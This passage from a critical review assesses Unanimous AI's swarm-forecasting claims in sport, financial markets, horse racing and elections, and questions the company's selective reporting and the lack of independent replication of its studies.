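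Polymarket's figure is also a poor measure of what its traders believed. The researchers went by which team had attracted more contracts, but a market's forecast is its price, and these contracts cost between 49 and 51 cents. The traders considered the games almost even, as one would expect against an accurate spread, so beating Polymarket here was little different from beating a coin toss.

Each participant also made a private prediction before the discussion. The 43 people who predicted at least 12 games averaged 52%, and the groups did better than 36 of them, but the researchers don't report how a majority vote of the private predictions would have done. They mention an earlier fantasy football study in which conversational swarms chose better players than the most popular choices in a survey (p < 0.001). The swarms' lead over the median individual in that study was less certain (p = 0.020).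 This suggests that the most popular choices did worse than a typical participant, which would make them a weak benchmark.

Three Unanimous AI employees and a co-author from Carnegie Mellon University ran a better-designed experiment on baseball forecasts (Schumann et al., 2026). They randomly gave half of their chat groups, each with four or five people, an AI agent that searched the web. Groups with the agent picked the winner 76.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for groups without it (p = 0.050). The agent made no significant difference to forecasts of the total number of runs. Because the groups worked separately, the study tested the effect of adding a search agent to a small discussion, not the accuracy of swarms. The agent could also have passed on bookmakers' odds or experts' picks.

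### Financial markets

In the company's first financial studies, traders forecast every Tuesday whether the S&P 500 share index, gold, gold-mining shares and crude oil would be higher or lower by Friday's close. *Artificial swarm intelligence amplifies accuracy when predicting financial markets* (Rosenberg, Pescetelli and Willcox, 2017) reports 61% accuracy for individuals and 77% for swarms over 14 weeks. The "26% increase" in its abstract is the relative gain over individuals. Unanimous AI's *Swarm AI Increases Accuracy of Financial Forecasts by as Much as 43%*, which gives the study's length as 16 weeks, adds that a majority vote scored 66%. The swarm's lead over the vote was therefore 11 percentage points.

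*“Human Swarming” Amplifies Accuracy and ROI when Forecasting Financial Markets* (Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2019) gives a fuller comparison, covering 19 weeks with 7 to 36 traders in each session. It also simulates investing $1,000 according to each method's forecasts, betting on rises or falls and reinvesting the whole amount every week.

| Method | Correct direction | Simulated return |
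|---|---|---|
| Average individual | 56.6% | 3.6% |
| Most popular answer | 66.2% | 8.9% |
| Swarm | 77.0% | 13.3% |
| Buying and holding all four assets | – | 2.0% |

This study is the company's best evidence on forecasting. The researchers report every forecast, not a selection, and the swarm was more accurate than a vote by the same traders (p = 0.022). Pooling the traders' separate answers accounts for nearly half of the gain over individuals, and the swarm accounts for the rest.

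The second half of that gain is uncertain for several reasons. The percentages correspond to about eight more correct forecasts than the vote produced, and those forecasts were not independent, because gold and gold-mining shares usually move together. The traders chose among four answers: up or down, each by a little or a lot. If the researchers took the most popular of the four, a majority expecting a rise could have split between the two "up" answers and lost to a minority expecting a fall. Schumann and colleagues do not say whether they grouped the answers by direction first. It is also unclear whether their 19 weeks include those of the 2017 study, which had the same assets and forecasting window and almost identical scores, so the two papers may not confirm the result independently.

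The investment returns are less certain than the accuracy. The swarm's lead over the vote in the simulation was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), and the researchers mention no trading costs. A weekly trading cost of 0.2% of the pot would take nearly four percentage points off the swarm's return over 19 weeks, and about as much off the vote's. The paper also gives two figures for the individuals' return, 0.7% in the abstract and 3.6% in the results.

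A third study, *Forecasting of Volatile Assets using Artificial Swarm Intelligence* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2021), included a small test with real money. Each week for nine weeks, groups of 8 to 16 MBA students at Cambridge predicted how 12 assets, mostly "meme stocks" popular on social media, would move over three days. Betting on the swarm's top choice to rise and its top choice to fall gained an average of 2.3% a week, compared with 1.6% for the crowd's choices and 0.96% for those of individuals. The swarm's lead was not statistically significant over either the crowd (p = 0.18) or individuals (p = 0.13).

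Those figures cap price moves at 20%, to limit the effect of a few extreme jumps. With a 10% cap, the swarm's gain fell to 1.8%, while the crowd and the individuals made small losses. Rosenberg and colleagues do not report the returns without a cap. Their "22.7% cumulative" return compounds the 2.3% gain over nine weeks, so it also depends on the cap.

For the real-money test, the researchers put $5,000 into the swarm's three strongest buy recommendations each week. After nine weeks, the account had grown by 2.0%, net of the broker's fees. The S&P 500 rose by an average of 0.4% in each three-day window, which compounds to about 3.7%. The 12 assets rose by an average of 1.62% per window, so splitting the money equally among them would have gained roughly 15% before fees.

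## Selective reporting and the lack of independent replication

The papers on sport and finance cover only some of the forecasts Unanimous AI's swarms have made. The company has also publicised predictions about horse races, awards and elections, which brought it wide press coverage.

### The Kentucky Derby

In May 2016, the technology site TechRepublic challenged Unanimous AI to name the first four horses in the Kentucky Derby in order, a bet known as a superfecta. According to CBS News, 20 participants used the company's software to narrow the field of 20 horses to four and then rank them. They got all four right, and the TechRepublic reporter collected $542.10 on a $1 bet. Unanimous AI's *Swarm A.I. Correctly Predicts the Kentucky Derby* (2016) notes that the picks had appeared the day before the race.

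A 20-horse race has 116,280 possible orders for the first four finishers. If bettors had thought every order equally likely, the correct one would have paid far more than 540 to 1. The swarm's pick was a long shot, but it was fairly popular with bettors.

The next year Churchill Downs, the racetrack that hosts the Derby, recruited racing experts for an official swarm. The swarm's top four picks finished fourth, eighth, tenth and first. Unanimous AI replied in *Swarming the Kentucky Derby* that the swarm had named two of the first four horses, while its members averaged 1.6 on their own. That difference is 0.4 horses in a single race, and it compares the swarm only with its average member. The company added that its guidance had included four of the first five finishers. But the guidance listed 11 horses, and 11 horses drawn at random from the field of 20 would include at least four of the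 first five 22% of the time.

Before the race, Rosenberg warned that "there's always luck involved" (quoted in BizTech, 2017). Afterwards the company concluded that some outcomes "are just not predictable". Morris (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Fails on Kentucky Derby Predictions*, took this to mean that the company accepted it had "essentially got lucky" in 2016, but the company was explaining the 2017 result. The company also said that the 2016 race had clearer favourites, which is plausible but makes the 2016 success less remarkable.

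It's unclear whether swarms predicted any Derbies after 2017. The 2017 miss had little effect on how the press covered the 2016 success. Four days after the 2017 race, Sports Illustrated (2017) described the partnership as producing "some of the most accurate predictions that racing has ever seen". When IEEE Spectrum covered the first X-ray study, it opened with the 2016 win and didn't mention the 2017 miss.

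### Why the number of attempts matters

Publishing a forecast in advance rules out hindsight, but the company can still choose which forecasts to talk about later. At fair odds, a 540-to-1 bet wins once in 541 attempts on average. Winning on the only attempt would be strong evidence of skill, but someone who made 280 such bets would have about a 40% chance of winning at least once by luck alone.

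Unanimous AI's blog once had 582 posts, 280 of them filed under sports predictions. That count isn't enough to estimate how lucky the Derby win was, because most of the company's sports forecasts are not long shots and one post can cover many games. An estimate would require a full list of the company's forecasts, with the odds against each.

Unanimous AI's *2016 Year in Predictions* (2016) contains only successes. Some were impressive, such as the baseball forecasts that the Boston Globe published in early August, which correctly named both World Series teams and the winner, the Chicago Cubs. (IEEE Spectrum put this four months before the Cubs reached the playoffs, but it was about two.) Other predictions were easier. The company counts predicting a quarter-point rise in US interest rates as a success, though it concedes that a rise was widely expected. It also boasts that a swarm beat an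 online readers' poll at predicting *Time* magazine's Person of the Year, but the poll measured whom readers preferred, not whom the editors would pick.

For the 2016 Oscars, Unanimous AI reports 76% accuracy, against 67% for the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. Newsweek had published the swarm's picks before the ceremony. Digital Trends gives the score as 11 out of 15, or 73%, from a swarm of seven people. With so few categories, the lead over FiveThirtyEight is one or two awards. IEEE Spectrum says swarms beat professional critics three years in a row, but gives no scores.

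The list also includes the 20 bets on the 2016 Super Bowl, which returned 36%. The following year a swarm predicted the exact final score, according to IEEE Spectrum. How much this striking result shows about swarms' accuracy depends on how many exact scores they have tried to predict. Unanimous AI still publicises such forecasts and made one for the 2026 Super Bowl.

### Elections

The company's list of successes omits its swarm's wrong prediction for the 2016 presidential election, although the list opens with Donald Trump's "unexpected victory" and the experts who failed to foresee the year's events. Shortly before the vote, 45 people took part in the last of three swarm sessions for TechRepublic (2016), which published their prediction that Hillary Clinton would win "by a little".

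On election day, the company asked a swarm only about the popular vote. According to Unanimous AI's *UNU ponders the POLLS on Election Day* (2016), researchers first asked who would win it, and then where the margin would fall between 3% and 5%, the range in national polls. The swarm predicted that Clinton would win by 3.7%. She won the popular vote by about 2%, a margin the swarm could not have chosen. In its post after the election, Unanimous AI pointed out that the swarm had been right about the winner of the popular vote, but did not mention the TechRepublic forecast.

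Unanimous AI (2020) claimed to have correctly predicted "the rise of Donald Trump" in 2016. The claim seems to go back to *A Swarm Intelligence Predicted the Rise of Donald Trump* (2015), which the company posted 11 months before the election, when Trump was competing for the Republican nomination. A reader in 2020 could easily have thought the claim referred to his winning the presidency.

The company's forecasts for the 2020 election were much better. On September 21, about six weeks before the vote, swarms picked the winner in 11 states, all correctly. These included Florida and North Carolina, which Trump won although the final polling averages favoured Joe Biden. The margins were less accurate. The swarms expected Biden to win Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and Arizona by more than two points each, and he won all three by less. Most of the other states had a clear favourite, but this was still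 a good result on a full set of forecasts made in advance.

### The 1,580% profit

Unanimous AI's *Swarming Vegas* carries the headline "AI Picks Score 1,580% Profit". A member of the company's football swarm bet $5 on a parlay, which pays only if every part of it wins, and received nearly $85, a profit of about $79. The parlay combined the swarm's two "Best Bets" in the Premier League with the match it considered most likely to end in a draw.

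A bet that returns 17 times the stake has about a 6% chance of winning if the odds are fair. If 20 members each placed a separate bet like this, there would be a 71% chance that at least one would win. The company says it often hears from people who have used its predictions "to win big". People who lost have less reason to write in. The company added that nobody was promising to turn every dollar into sixteen, but it gave no total for all the members' bets.

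### The research papers

Selective reporting is a smaller problem in the research papers, because several of them follow swarms through a long series of games. The researchers could not drop a bad week from such a series without readers noticing, but they could still choose which series to write up. When *Swarming Vegas* appeared, the company had swarms predict a full round of games in four sports leagues every week. The company's Premier League paper covers five weeks of a roughly nine-month season.

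Unanimous AI lists about 40 papers on its publications page and identifies two as journal articles. One appeared in *California Management Review*. The other, the 2019 X-ray study, appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*, which the company calls "Journal Nature, Digital Medicine". That journal has the same publisher as *Nature* but is a separate publication. Most of the other papers appeared at conferences, which is normal in computing and doesn't make them wrong. Peer reviewers can catch errors in a paper, but they rarely learn about forecasts that the authors left out.

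None of the titles mentions a failure, and at least ten entries use some form of the word "amplify". The papers themselves disclose more than their titles do. The hockey paper, for example, reports that its overall result was not statistically significant.

Unpublished failures probably can't explain the whole record. Swarms did significantly better than even a vote or a crowd average in tests including the pooled X-ray diagnoses, the student teams and the 19-week market study. If swarms had no real advantage, about one test in 20 would reach significance by luck, so three such results would take about 60 tests, and stronger results would take more.

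However, researchers who can analyse each study in several ways need far fewer studies. With five independent chances per study, 23% of studies would produce at least one significant result, so about 13 studies would be enough to produce three such studies. Unequal comparisons, such as those that gave the swarm a second look, could also create an apparent advantage even if no failed studies went unreported.

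If the researchers had registered their analysis plans in advance, readers could see how much freedom the researchers had in analyzing the data. The publications page mentions no registered plans or public datasets. Patel and colleagues share the data from the 2019 X-ray study only on request.

The software is also closed to inspection. Shah and colleagues, who ran the knee study at UCSF, describe a proprietary algorithm on a cloud server that takes into account the number of participants, their initial preferences, consistency and conviction, and the type of answers on offer. Outsiders can test its answers, but they can't rebuild it or check whether the company changed it between studies.

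The company's best defence is that researchers from Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon, who have their own reputations to protect, have worked on its studies. The outside authors' control of the 2019 X-ray study is a safeguard against bias, but it isn't a replication by a separate team. When the company wrote in 2020 that "numerous academic studies" had validated its technology, its examples included the X-ray study and a financial study with MIT, both of which its employees had co-written.

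### Is the UCSF study independent?

Of the accuracy studies on medical images, group intelligence, sport and markets, only the UCSF knee study has no author from Unanimous AI. Its 13 authors all worked at UCSF. But the UCSF Center for Intelligent Imaging calls the study "a research collaboration with Unanimous AI" and quotes the company's director of research and development, Gregg Willcox, on the benefits of swarming.

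Any test of the product has to use the company's platform, so using it does not make the study less independent. Help from the company with the design or analysis would be a reason for caution, but technical support would not. It is unclear from UCSF's account of the collaboration which kind of help the company gave.

Even if the UCSF team worked independently, it tested the software on a new task rather than trying to replicate an earlier result, and its study was too small to establish that the swarm did better than a vote. The researchers also left one scan out of the comparisons because the five residents' swarm failed to agree on it. This makes the swarm look slightly better, since failing to reach an answer is a weakness of the method. The centre's summary reports improvements of 23% and up to 30%, but these are gains of 0.23 and 0.30 in Cohen's kappa, the study's measure of agreement.

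The known tests include a partly independent study but no fully independent replication. Other tests may exist, since the company's publications page omits even the UCSF study.

Some outside researchers have borrowed the idea without testing it on people. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, cite Unanimous AI's hockey and financial papers as evidence that collective judgement works. Their own experiment pooled answers from three language models on eight estimation tasks. Pooling reduced the error, but the models answered separately, so the experiment tested averaging. Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, built a network of language models that rank one another's answers. The network scored 85.9% on a set of difficult questions, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote of the same models, but this is evidence for a different ranking method, used by machines.

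### Critics and open tournaments

Detailed criticism of the company's research is hard to find. Morris is a named sceptic, but his article concerns a single horse race. The discussion site Slashdot covered the same race under the headline *Swarm AI Spectacularly Fails To Predict Kentucky Derby Winners A Second Time* (2017), which wrongly implies that the swarm had also failed in 2016. An anonymous commenter there made the more useful argument that prediction markets pool opinions better because they reward accurate forecasters and punish the rest. When the company replied to its Derby critics, it compared the swarm with the swarm's individual members but did not address prediction markets.

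An open forecasting tournament would remove many of these doubts. The organisers set the questions and the scoring rule in advance, record when each forecast arrives and publish the scores, so an entrant can't leave out its failures. Unanimous AI could enter a swarm and, separately, the average forecast of a similar group whose members each worked alone and answered every question twice. A few hundred questions on unrelated events would give a much clearer idea of what the swarm adds.
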